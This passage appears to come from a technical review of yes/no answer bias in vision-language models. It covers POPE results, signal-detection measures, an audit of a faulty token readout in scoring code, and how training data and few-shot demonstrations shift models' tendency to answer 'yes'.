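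Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than earlier caption-based tests because the wording of the prompt matters less. When they asked LLaVA the questions in four wordings, its F1 score (explained below) varied only between 66.7 and 68.7. This is weak evidence of stability because always answering "yes" scores 66.7 on POPE under any wording, so a model that says "yes" to nearly everything will always look stable.

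Their check on whether the answers reflect what a model perceives is more convincing. They compared InstructBLIP's and MiniGPT-4's answers with captions written by the same models. InstructBLIP said "no" to 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 said "no" to 1,445, of which 5 appeared. This supports reading a "no" as a sign that the model does not perceive the object. The check is less informative about false "yes" answers, since a model can say "yes" to an object that it would never mention in a caption.

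The yes-rate also depends on how the objects are labeled. When Li and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, InstructBLIP's yes-rate on adversarial questions rose from 69.0% to 83.6%, while MiniGPT-4's fell from 66.7% to 52.1%.

### Newer models lean both ways

In more recent results, few models answer "yes" to nearly every question. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, ran nine open-weight models on 200 questions from each POPE split. They left out closed models because their other measurements need full token probabilities. The table gives each model's yes-rate and adversarial accuracy, and the d′ and *c* calculated from them.

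| Model | Yes-rate, random | Yes-rate, adversarial | Accuracy, adversarial | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.0% | 38.0% | 86.0% | 2.70 | +0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.5% | 38.5% | 86.5% | 2.73 | +0.69 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 39.0% | 43.0% | 83.0% | 1.99 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0% | 50.0% | 85.0% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.5% | 51.5% | 81.5% | 1.80 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.0% | 52.0% | 84.0% | 2.00 | −0.08 |
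| Llama-3.2-11B | 52.0% | 62.5% | 80.5% | 1.94 | −0.50 |
| Molmo2-4B | 55.0% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 1.48 | −0.66 |

Even on the adversarial questions, which are the most likely to draw a false "yes", three of the nine models lean toward "no", three are close to even and three lean toward "yes". With 200 questions, each yes-rate has a margin of error of about five points, so the middle three could lean slightly either way. The two Qwen2.5-VL models and the last three in the table are well outside that margin. The d′ values are less certain. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B said "yes" to only 2 of the 100 questions about absent objects, and one more would have lowered its d′ from 2.70 to about 2.5.

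A lean toward "no" also causes errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 26 of the 100 objects that were present. Molmo2-4B, which leans toward "yes", said "yes" to 40 of the 100 absent ones. Unlike MCB in 2016, Molmo2-4B would benefit from a better threshold. If its d′ stayed at 1.90 and its threshold moved to the midpoint, its accuracy would rise from 77.5% to about 83%.

Papers that don't report the yes-rate often include enough data to calculate it. On a balanced test, it equals recall (*H*) divided by twice the precision. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct. *SAVAA* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, reports both recall and precision for POPE questions on three collections of images. Its figures give InternVL3.5-8B a yes-rate of about 52% on the random split and 60% on the popular one. Qwen3-VL-8B has yes-rates of about 48% and 53% on the same splits, compared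 with 43.0% and 46.5% in Hong and Quan's smaller sample, so it is unclear whether the model leans toward "yes" or "no" on popular objects.

Recall alone can be very misleading. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked models POPE questions about objects that were present, and the models said "yes" to between 93% and 99% of them. They then used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated, which made "no" the right answer. Six of the models still said "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 99% to 34%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell only from 97% to 63%. So a good part of LLaVA-1.5's recall didn't depend on seeing the object.

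### A lean that came from the scoring code

All these figures depend on the evaluator correctly recording the model's answers. The readout is the rule for turning a model's output into "yes" or "no", and an October 2026 audit showed that a faulty readout can create a strong yes bias by itself.

Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, had set out to reproduce a published result with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their baseline on the adversarial split came out higher than the three published baselines they meant to beat, by between 1.2 and 8.7 points of F1. F1 is POPE's main score and combines precision with recall:

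$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of correct "yes" answers, *FP* the number of wrong "yes" answers, and *FN* the number of wrong "no" answers. The evaluation code compared the model's scores for the tokens "yes" and "no" and took the token with the higher score as the answer.

LLaVA-1.5's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has four tokens each for "yes" and "no" because it distinguishes capital from small letters and attaches the preceding space to a word in the middle of a text. The prompt ends with a label that opens the assistant's turn, and the answer follows it in mid-text, so LLaVA-1.5 writes a capitalized word with a space in front. The two-token readout instead looked up the lowercase words without a space, which the model did not produce on any of the 9,000 POPE questions.

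The code was comparing two tokens that the model ranked below its top choice. Jayakumar and Thilak compared the code's answers with those of an eight-token readout, which compares the highest-scoring of the four "yes" tokens with the highest-scoring of the four "no" tokens. The eight-token readout gives the same answer as the word the model writes. Both readouts used the same model and outputs. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Jayakumar and Thilak's counts.

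| POPE split | Readout | Yes-rate | F1 | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Eight tokens | 0.452 | 0.822 | 1.95 | +0.19 |
| Adversarial | Two tokens | 0.760 | 0.761 | 1.58 | −0.94 |
| Popular | Eight tokens | 0.434 | 0.850 | 2.26 | +0.31 |
| Popular | Two tokens | 0.707 | 0.796 | 1.88 | −0.82 |
| Random | Eight tokens | 0.411 | 0.871 | 2.72 | +0.54 |
| Random | Two tokens | 0.644 | 0.840 | 2.21 | −0.66 |

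LLaVA-1.5 leans slightly toward "no" on every split under the eight-token readout, but the two-token readout makes the same answers appear to lean heavily toward "yes".

The two-token readout erred only toward "yes". It recorded "yes" every time the model wrote "Yes", but it also recorded "yes" on 924 of the 1,644 adversarial questions where the model wrote "No". The model's "No" was correct on 660 of those 924, so the readout made these answers wrong. On the other 264, the model had missed an object that was present, and the readout's error gave the correct answer. Correct "yes" answers therefore rose from 1,174 to 1,438 and wrong ones from 182 to 842, which raised recall from 0.783 to 0.959 and lowered precision from 0.866 to 0.631.

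The unused lowercase tokens seem to follow the model's evidence loosely. Among the adversarial questions that the model answered with "No", the readout recorded "yes" for 81% of those where the object was present and 50% of those where it was absent. In the random split, where the absent objects were less plausible, the figure for absent objects was only 31%. The lowercase tokens follow the evidence less well than the tokens the model writes, which is why d′ falls along with *c*. The faulty readout accepted 96% of the present objects and 56% of the absent ones. If it had reached that 96% only by lowering the threshold, it would have accepted about 42% of the absent ones.

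### The same readouts on four other models

Jayakumar and Thilak then ran four more models on all three splits. They applied LLaVA-1.5's two-token and eight-token lists unchanged, built a list from each model's own tokenizer, and searched the generated text for the first "yes" or "no". These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split:

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
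|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.707 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.667 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A readout that records "yes" for every question has an F1 of 0.667, because half of its "yes" answers are correct (precision 0.5) and it misses no object (recall 1). A readout that always records "no" never gets a correct "yes", so its F1 is zero. Neither readout depends on the image, and both have an accuracy of 50%, so F1 is a poor score for comparing models that lean in different directions.

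Token lists represent pieces of text as numbers, and LLaVA-1.5's numbers stand for different pieces of text in the vocabularies of the first two models in the table. With the wrong list, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral appeared to always say "yes" or always say "no", depending on how many numbers the code compared. Its actual yes-rate on the first 500 adversarial questions was 54.6%.

Searching the text can also fail. For InstructBLIP, the decoded text didn't begin with the answer, so the search found a "yes" or "no" in the wrong place and the score fell to exactly 0.667. The list from each model's own tokenizer was the only readout that worked for all five models.

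Jayakumar and Thilak recommend recording the first token that a model generates for every question, which would have exposed the error at once. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), another study that uses the adversarial split, takes similar care. It builds a separate list of yes/no tokens for each model and removes a token that consists only of the space marker, because otherwise "yes" and "no" could both appear to begin with the same token.

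### What the audit can't settle about published gains

The faulty readout lowered LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the adversarial split by 6.13 points. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that report improving this model on the same split. Five report smaller gains, between 0.70 and 5.76 points, and the sixth reports a gain of 10.81. The papers' baselines for the same unmodified model range from 73.54 to 82.07.

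Jayakumar and Thilak explicitly decline to attribute any of these gains to faulty scoring. None of the six papers states its readout, and they couldn't confirm that any published method used the two-token version. An evaluator who searched the generated text could have avoided the error entirely. Their own baseline can't be substituted for the published ones, because they ran the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and the other papers may have used higher precision, a different prompt or a different way of generating text. They therefore calculate no corrected gains and don't claim that any method is ineffective. They also can't say whether the 6.13-point effect would be the same at higher precision.

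The audit shows that a small coding error can produce a difference as large as most published improvements, but it doesn't show how often anyone has made that error. The error also can't explain the yes-rates near 100% in the original POPE paper, because Li and colleagues looked for the words "yes" and "no" in the generated text. A gain within one paper is still informative if the method and its baseline used the same readout and precision, but comparing F1 scores across papers is much riskier.

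### Two careful measurements that disagree

Even evaluations without the two-token error can disagree about which way a model leans. Chan and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split and reported an accuracy of 82.23% and a yes-rate of 57.90%. Since the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions, these figures imply that the model answered "yes" for about 90% of the objects that were present and 26% of those that were absent. The remaining values in the first row of the table follow from these two rates.

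| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE adversarial | Yes-rate | Accuracy | F1 | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 57.9% | 82.2% | 0.835 | 1.94 | −0.32 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak, eight tokens | 45.2% | 83.1% | 0.822 | 1.95 | +0.19 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak, two tokens | 76.0% | 69.9% | 0.761 | 1.58 | −0.94 |

In the first two rows, sensitivity is almost identical, so the model told present objects from absent ones about equally well in both studies. Only the threshold differs, by enough to turn a mild lean toward "no" into a mild lean toward "yes". F1 and accuracy also rank the two results differently, because F1 rewards the extra "yes" answers.

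At least two differences between the set-ups could explain this. Chan and colleagues added "Answer only 'yes' or 'no'" to each question and describe a system message at the start of the input, while the audit's prompt contained only the image and the question between the two speaker labels. The audit also used 4-bit weights, and if Chan and colleagues ran the model at higher precision, that could shift the balance between "yes" and "no".

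A side experiment in the audit suggests that the prompt is the likelier cause. Jayakumar and Thilak gave LLaVA-1.6-Mistral the first 500 adversarial questions in two prompt formats, with the same 4-bit weights and the same readout. Its yes-rate was 54.6% with the format made for LLaVA-1.5 and 41.4% with its own, and *c* moved from −0.22 to +0.48. The 13-point drop in yes-rate is about as large as the gap between the two studies. *Represented but misread* also concludes, from text-only experiments, that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. But LLaVA-1.6-Mistral is a different model, so running LLaVA-1.5 with both prompts at both precisions would show which difference matters.

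## How training data teaches models to expect yes

A model learns a threshold for answering "yes" during training, though the wording of a prompt can move it. The oldest explanation for the lean toward "yes" is that the people who wrote the training questions were looking at the pictures as they wrote.

People tend to ask about what they see in a photograph, so they mostly ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" when there is one. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming. In the 2015 VQA data, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that start with "Is there a clock". Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy, without using the image or the rest of the question.

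Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, measured how well such regularities alone could be used to answer yes/no questions about the dataset's clip-art scenes. Always answering "yes" scored 68.67%. Giving the most common training answer for a question's first four words scored 75.11%. A neural network that received the whole question but not the scene scored 78.90%. Their best network, which also received the scene, scored 79.20%, 0.3 points higher.

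Priming sometimes favors "no". The clip-art test set has 22 questions that start with "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scores 98.18%. Most trees in the scenes have leaves, but people think to ask about leaves only when a tree has none. Priming gives each kind of question an expected answer, which is more often "yes" because people more often ask about things they can see.

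### Why equal numbers of "yes" and "no" are not enough

Goyal and colleagues argue that a dataset in which half the answers are "yes" would not solve the problem, because a model can learn a separate expectation for each kind of question. They report that the answer to "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to "Is the man standing" is "no" 69% of the time.

In a test with 284 clock questions and 716 standing questions, those rates would make 500 of the correct answers "yes" and 500 "no", so always answering "yes" would score only 50%. But a program that answers "yes" to every clock question and "no" to every standing question would get 278 + 494 = 772 right, or 77%, without using any image. Its yes-rate would be 28%, so the usual measure would show a lean toward "no".

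The overall answer frequencies, *P*(*A*), are even here, but the frequencies for a given question, *P*(*A* | *Q*), are lopsided. To make the image necessary, a dataset has to ask the same question about different images, with different answers.

### Editing clip-art scenes

Zhang and colleagues built such a dataset first for yes/no questions, using clip art because people can edit it. Workers saw a scene, a question and its answer, and had to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky.

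The workers received 17,760 questions and produced new scenes for 15,623 of them. The other 12% needed something the clip-art library lacked, such as rain. In some other cases, the ten people who answered the question for an edited scene disagreed with its editor. About a fifth of the balanced test set therefore still has no counterpart with the opposite answer.

The next table gives accuracy and paired accuracy ("Pairs") on the balanced test.

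| Input to the model | Accuracy, unbalanced training | Accuracy, balanced training | Pairs, unbalanced training | Pairs, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 65.98 | 63.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Question and whole scene | 65.89 | 71.03 | 3.20 | 23.13 |
| Question and the objects it names | 68.08 | 74.65 | 9.84 | 34.73 |

Always answering "no", the more common answer in the balanced data, scores 63.85 because of partial credit. The models trained on unbalanced scenes scored only slightly higher, although two of them received the scene as input. Training on balanced data improved both of those models, and extra data can't explain the improvement because the two training sets were similar in size, with roughly 22,000 and 20,000 questions. Even so, the best model's pair score was only ten points above random guessing.

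### Finding a second photograph

Nobody could edit real photographs this way in 2016, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph instead. For each question, whatever its answer type, a worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the second photograph had to show a woman doing something else.

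Workers found no complement for 22% of the questions, about 135,000. Sometimes the object was so small that the similar photographs didn't contain it. Sometimes the alternative answer was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of questions, workers did pick a photograph, but the new annotators' most common answer matched the old one. The questions left without a complement probably include many of the most predictable ones, so the method works least well where the language prior is strongest.

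Tests on the balanced set showed how much existing models relied on the old answer patterns. MCB's score, for example, fell from 60.36 to 54.22. Goyal and colleagues then retrained MCB, first on a balanced set about as large as the old one and then on the full balanced set.

| MCB, tested on balanced photographs | Yes/No | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced training data | 70.40 | 31.61 | 47.90 | 54.22 |
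| Balanced data, about the same amount | 74.89 | 34.69 | 47.43 | 56.08 |
| Full balanced data, about twice as much | 77.37 | 36.66 | 51.23 | 59.14 |

The middle row separates the effect of balance from that of more data, which Kafle and Kanan's retraining of MCB could not do. Balance alone recovered 1.9 of the 6.1 points lost, and nearly all of that (1.7 points) came from Yes/No questions. Accuracy on Other questions, which are open-ended, fell slightly. Doubling the data then added another 3.1 points and raised accuracy on all three types, most of all on Other.

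A second model, HieCoAtt, gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs after unbalanced training, and still did so in 49.4% after balanced training. The share of pairs it got entirely right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. These pairs cover all answer types, and neither these results nor the accuracies above measure how often a model said "yes".

### Instruction data with few reasons to say "no"

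Current vision-language models learn from more than VQA questions. After a first stage that matches images with text, they go through instruction tuning, which trains them on example requests with good replies. Language models write many of these examples from captions. A caption lists what is in a picture, so questions written from it lean toward "yes", as do questions written by someone looking at the picture.

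Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, argue that the yes bias arose because most models of the time had seen only positive instructions, meaning ones that fit the image. Their remedy was LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions that GPT-4 wrote from detailed image descriptions. It includes negative instructions, which mention an absent object, give a present object the wrong attributes, or misstate a fact such as a name or date.

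Two models, mPLUG-Owl and MiniGPT-4, were tuned on this data and tested on MME, a broad benchmark of yes/no questions. mPLUG-Owl improved from 62% to 69% on questions with the answer "yes" and from 55% to 78% on those with the answer "no". MiniGPT-4 improved from 53% to 58% on "yes" questions and from 54% to 68% on "no" questions. Accuracy rose on both kinds, so the tuning did more than lower the yes-rate. But before tuning, both models were close to chance on this test and neither leaned much toward one answer. The new data was also more varied than the old.

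In a smaller but more direct test of the claim, Liu and colleagues trained models on different ratios of positive to negative instructions and had them answer only "Yes" or "No". Accuracy on positive instructions was 95% at a ratio of two to one, 92% at one to one, 87% at one to two, and 10% after training on negatives alone. Accuracy on negative instructions rose as their share grew. The ratio can evidently bias a model toward either answer, and a model trained only on negatives answers "no" to nearly everything.

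The test questions came from the same GPT-4 procedure as the training questions, though, and the lesson carried over poorly to POPE. On a balanced test, accuracy *A* and *F*₁ together determine the yes-rate:

$$\text{yes-rate} = \frac{1 + F_1 - 2A}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

On the adversarial split, the tuned mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 0.65 and an *F*₁ of 0.73, which imply a yes-rate of about 80%. Although its training data included many negative instructions, it still answered "yes" to most questions about absent objects.

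### Equal answers in training, unequal answers in use

In *CIEM*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained InstructBLIP with negative examples. They had ChatGPT write 1.5 million question-answer pairs from the captions of 110,000 COCO photographs. Questions about things in the caption had the answer "yes", and questions about similar or easily confused things had the answer "no". One version of the training used only the answers, and another added a short explanation to each. For comparison, they also tuned InstructBLIP on LLaVA's instruction data.

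All of these experiments used InstructBLIP with two language models, Vicuna-7B and T5-XL. The same procedure generated the test questions from other photographs, and the answer to 51% of the questions was "yes". The table's last two columns are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Language model | Added training | True-yes accuracy | True-no accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 93.4% | 66.2% | 1.92 | −0.54 |
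| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA data | 93.9% | 61.9% | 1.85 | −0.62 |
| Vicuna-7B | Yes/no, bare answers | 44.2% | 96.9% | 1.72 | +1.01 |
| Vicuna-7B | Yes/no, with explanations | 87.9% | 84.7% | 2.19 | −0.07 |
| T5-XL | None | 93.3% | 53.7% | 1.59 | −0.70 |
| T5-XL | LLaVA data | 93.8% | 52.2% | 1.59 | −0.74 |
| T5-XL | Yes/no, bare answers | 86.5% | 77.4% | 1.86 | −0.18 |
| T5-XL | Yes/no, with explanations | 91.8% | 74.5% | 2.05 | −0.37 |

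After training on bare answers, the Vicuna version went from a clear lean toward "yes" to a much stronger lean toward "no", and it missed more than half of what was there. Its sensitivity fell slightly. After the same training, the T5 version was close to even between "yes" and "no" and more sensitive than before. So the proportion of "yes" in the training data doesn't determine the proportion of "yes" in a model's answers. Adding explanations to the training answers also made a large difference, although it doesn't change the proportion of "yes" in the data.

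The LLaVA rows are also a modest test of the claim. If affirmative data makes a model say "yes", adding more of it should lower *c*. It did in both versions, but by less than 0.1. InstructBLIP already leaned toward "yes", which may be why the extra data had little effect.

The yes/no training did little harm to performance elsewhere. The VQAv2 score fell from 76.6 to 74.4 in the Vicuna version, where tuning on LLaVA's data had already brought it down to 74.9, and from 73.4 to 73.0 in the T5 version (with explanations).

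### Negatives that match a model's own mistakes

Hu, Tu and Sang (2024) point out in *Prescribing the Right Remedy* that the absent objects in GPT-4's negative instructions are often far-fetched, such as a giraffe in an indoor scene. This may explain the poor POPE result, since a model needs hardly any training to reject such objects. The objects that models actually hallucinate are more ordinary and vary from model to model. MiniGPT-4 most often hallucinated clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often hallucinated people and cars.

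They therefore had each model describe 2,000 COCO photographs, used an object detector to find objects the model had made up, and wrote questions about them with the answer "no". These are the results on POPE's adversarial split, with yes-rates calculated from the formula above.

| Model | Added training | Accuracy | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 51.4% | 0.628 | 81% |
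| MiniGPT-4 | LRV-Instruction | 66.9% | 0.641 | 42% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Targeted questions | 73.5% | 0.760 | 60% |
| mPLUG-Owl | None | 54.6% | 0.294 | 14% |
| mPLUG-Owl | LRV-Instruction | 61.2% | 0.535 | 33% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Targeted questions | 63.0% | 0.662 | 60% |

The mPLUG-Owl rows are odd. The original POPE paper reported a yes-rate of 98.7% for a model of that name on this split, but here it is 14%. The most likely reason seems to be a different prompt or readout, especially if replies containing neither "yes" nor "no" were counted as "no". If the figures are right, the same LRV data that made MiniGPT-4 say "yes" less often made mPLUG-Owl say it more often, which we wouldn't expect if negative examples simply pushed models toward "no".

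The targeted questions had the best accuracy for both models, but they had the advantage of sharing POPE's question wording and source of photographs. Hu, Tu and Sang ran a fairer comparison on MiniGPT-4, using the same images and 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples from each method. The targeted set still did better on POPE and on AMBER, another hallucination test. Since the yes/no mix was identical, the difference must come from the questions' content or wording.

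### Leans that the training mix doesn't explain

Chan and colleagues call such references to imbalanced training data "tentative", and their list includes both *CIEM* and *Prescribing the Right Remedy*. That description is a little harsh for the ratio experiment, which did vary the training mix, but it is fair for most of the others. Adding negative examples can reduce a yes bias whatever caused it, so the reduction doesn't show that imbalanced data was the cause.

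Their own measurements are awkward for a simple version of the claim. They ran one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on several benchmarks where half the answers are "yes". Its yes-rate was 42% on MME, 53% on POPE as a whole, 86% on NaturalBench and 95% on Winoground. The training data was the same throughout. The lean is largest on tests that turn on small differences between images or captions, which suggests that the model falls back on "yes" when it can't tell. Training may well have taught it that fallback, but the share of affirmative examples can't by itself explain why the model uses it on one test and not on another. (Chan and colleagues' own explanation involves attention.)

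Borji found no lean toward "yes" in three earlier models. *BinaryVQA* has 62.8% "yes" answers, so a model that favors "yes" should lose accuracy on a balanced selection of its questions. Borji drew 50 random sets of 2,000 "yes" and 2,000 "no" questions and averaged the results. The simple baseline scored 62.4% on these sets and 62.5% on the full test, Pythia 72.2% and 72.1%, and OFA 75% on both. Always answering "yes" would have scored 62.8% on the full test but only 50% on the balanced sets, so the baseline's score of about 62% did not come from constant "yes" answers.

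This result is consistent with the training-data account. Pythia won the 2018 VQA challenge and OFA led the VQAv2 leaderboard, so both presumably learned from the balanced photographs, and one would expect that training to produce models without a lean.

When Borji replaced every picture with a black one, OFA's accuracy fell to 36.4%. He takes this as a sign that OFA needs the image, which is true, but the score is also close to the 37.2% it would get by always answering "no", so OFA seems to default to "no" without an image. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports the opposite for newer models, which often answer "yes" to POPE-style questions even without visual input. It suggests that the bias passes from the language model to the vision-language model built on it, which would put the cause before instruction tuning. Separating the two explanations requires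 testing the language model as it was before any visual training.

Instruction tuning can also strengthen a model's reliance on text, whether or not the training data has more "yes" answers than "no". *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) tracked LLaVA-1.5-7B during instruction tuning and compared its gains over time with the image and with text alone. The two curves were nearly identical, so most of what the model learned at this stage didn't depend on the image.

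Preference training, which teaches a model to favor better replies over worse ones, can turn a lean toward "yes" into a lean toward "no". *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favored "yes" on NaturalBench but answered "no" more often than "yes" after preference training. It attributes the change to better perception and reasoning. On a balanced test, however, better perception should lower the yes-rate only to 50%, so at least part of the change was probably a shift in the models' threshold for answering "yes".

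### A yes bias from training without yes/no questions

The hardest case for the claim is a November 2026 experiment whose training data had no yes/no questions. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,996 three-option questions about positions, colors, counts and parts, then tested it on 444 questions from each POPE split, over three training runs.

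On the adversarial split, the yes-rate rose from 43.0% to 61.7%. The model said "yes" to 88.7% of the present objects, up from 74.8%, but also to about 35% of the absent ones, up from 11%. These rates give a fall in *c* from +0.27 to −0.41 and in d′ from 1.88 to 1.60. Training on the correct answers alone, without the extra terms in Chodavarapu's method that penalize the wrong options, still raised the yes-rate to 58.8%, so those terms didn't cause the rise.

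In an earlier, flawed version of the training, about 97% of the scored positions were placeholders for the image instead of words of the answer. This training taught the model almost nothing about the right answers, but it raised the yes-rate to 86.3% on average, with large differences between runs. So fine-tuning can cause a yes bias merely by disturbing a model.

A broader version of the training-data account could still be right. Every question in Chodavarapu's set concerns objects that are in the image. "What color is the handle?" isn't answered with "yes", but it presupposes a handle, and a model trained on thousands of such questions could learn that whatever a question names is in the image. This would also be visual priming, but the expectation would come from the questions instead of the answers. Chodavarapu doesn't test this idea, and it can't easily explain the flawed version.

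His results on true/false statements about spatial relations complicate it further. The original LLaVA-1.5 answered "true" to 74% of the statements with the options in one order and 98.5% in the other. After training on all question types, or on everything except spatial questions, it answered "true" to between 92% and 100% in both orders. Before this training, its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, chose option A for about four statements in five, whether that option was "true" or "false". The same corrected training didn't make it answer "true" regardless of order.

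## What demonstrations in the prompt do to yes/no answers

Training gives a model its usual threshold for "yes", and a few solved examples in the prompt can move that threshold without changing any weights. Suppose four photographs of food precede the question "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", each with its own yes/no question and answer. The model can pick up the answer format (one word with no explanation), the frequency of each answer (perhaps three "yes" and one "no"), and how to use the image (for instance, that visible ham makes the answer "no"). Format and frequency have nothing to do with what the photographs show, but both can change a Yes/No score.

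### How much of the gain is format

A single demonstration can account for most of the gain from few-shot prompting on VQAv2. *LIVE* tested IDEFICS-9B, an open model built on Flamingo's design, on 10,000 validation questions. Accuracy was 29.25 with no demonstrations, 51.39 with one and 56.18 with 32, so the first demonstration added 22 of the 27 points gained. A model can't learn much about how to read other photographs from one random example, but it can learn that answers are short, and exact matching rewards short answers.

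Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023) tested the format explanation more directly in *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*. They used A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need commonsense knowledge, and scored each reply both as the model wrote it and after a separate language model had cut it down to a short answer. OpenFlamingo received examples with images, while the other models received text-only examples.

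| Change in accuracy from adding examples | Reply as written | Reply cut to a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | +16.34 | +0.47 |
| OpenFlamingo | +11.01 | +5.25 |
| LLaVA | +7.87 | −4.84 |
| BLIP-2 (OPT) | +0.26 | −6.80 |

Kosmos-2 and LLaVA appeared to gain from examples in the prompt because the examples made their answers shorter. Without examples, LLaVA's replies were so long that it scored about 0.4% by string matching, but it scored about 51% after a second model shortened them. OpenFlamingo kept about half of its gain after the same shortening, so its examples probably did more than set the answer format.

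Demonstrations can change how a model words its answer, which complicates any comparison of yes-rates with and without them. Asked whether a pizza is vegetarian, a model given no examples may reply "It looks vegetarian to me", which a search for "yes" would miss. After a few examples, the same model may write "yes". Its recorded yes-rate then rises, although both replies give the same answer.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, tested Flamingo-style models while altering one part of the demonstrations at a time. Replacing the answers with random English words brought accuracy close to zero. Replacing each answer with a different answer to the same question made little difference, even though the new answer often didn't fit the image. For a yes/no question, this replacement would normally swap "yes" and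 "no". Accuracy apparently depended more on whether the demonstration answers were plausible than on whether they were correct.

Removing the demonstration photographs, or replacing them with blank ones, also had little effect, but removing the photograph that the question was about cut VQA performance by up to half. Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the models' design. In the layers that bring in visual information, each piece of text has access only to the image immediately before it, so a demonstration photograph can influence the final answer only indirectly, through the demonstration's text. They saw similar behavior in Qwen-VL, which doesn't have this design, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

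### Why frequency matters more with two answers

If half of the available yes/no examples have the answer "yes", four random ones will all have the same answer with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

If four examples are drawn at random from a pool with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, half of all draws split three to one, and only three in eight are even. With 16 examples, a unanimous prompt is almost impossible, but a split of 12 to 4 or more uneven occurs about 8% of the time.

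Prompts drawn from all of VQAv2 are more lopsided, because only about 37.6% of its questions are yes/no. If "yes" and "no" are equally common answers to those questions, four random demonstrations include no yes/no example 15% of the time and examples of both answers 28% of the time. In the remaining 57% of prompts, only one of the two answers appears.

This problem affects open-ended questions less. Four such examples might have the answers "mozzarella", "white", "surfing" and "left", and repeating any of them would rarely make sense for the next question. When the next question is yes/no, every "yes" in the prompt is a possible answer to it.

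Following the frequencies isn't always a mistake. Under the signal detection model, if a share π of the questions has the true answer "yes", a model makes the fewest errors when its criterion is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Take a model with a d′ of 2 and a prompt with three "yes" examples and one "no". If the model treats 75% as the true share of "yes" answers, its criterion moves from 0 to −0.55. Its accuracy then rises from 84% to 87% on a test where 75% of the answers are "yes". On a balanced test, its accuracy falls to 81% and its yes-rate rises to 63%. After four "yes" examples, a model that treated 100% as the true share would always answer "yes".

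An evaluator who draws new demonstrations for every question could easily miss this. Suppose that half the prompts have three "yes" demonstrations for every "no", and the other half have the reverse. The overall yes-rate is then 50% and *c* is 0, but d′ calculated from all the answers together falls from 2 to about 1.7. The drop comes from the model's threshold moving from prompt to prompt, though it can make the model seem worse at reading images. To find the cause, the evaluator has to group the answers by the share of "yes" demonstrations in the prompt.

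### Label frequencies in medical images

Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, varied that share in two medical tasks with two possible answers. One was to judge whether a skin lesion was malignant in photographs from the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) collection. The other was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commercial models that are now well out of date. They kept the number of demonstrations constant while raising the share with a positive label.

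The models gave positive answers more often when the prompt contained more positive examples, even though the test images were the same. Xu and colleagues describe the relation as nearly linear. The two exceptions came from CheXpert prompts in which every example was positive, so the pattern is least certain when all the examples have the same answer. Xu and colleagues left Claude out of the CheXpert results because it declined to answer too often. Text-only language models were already known to follow the majority label in the same way, and to favor whichever label came last in the prompt.

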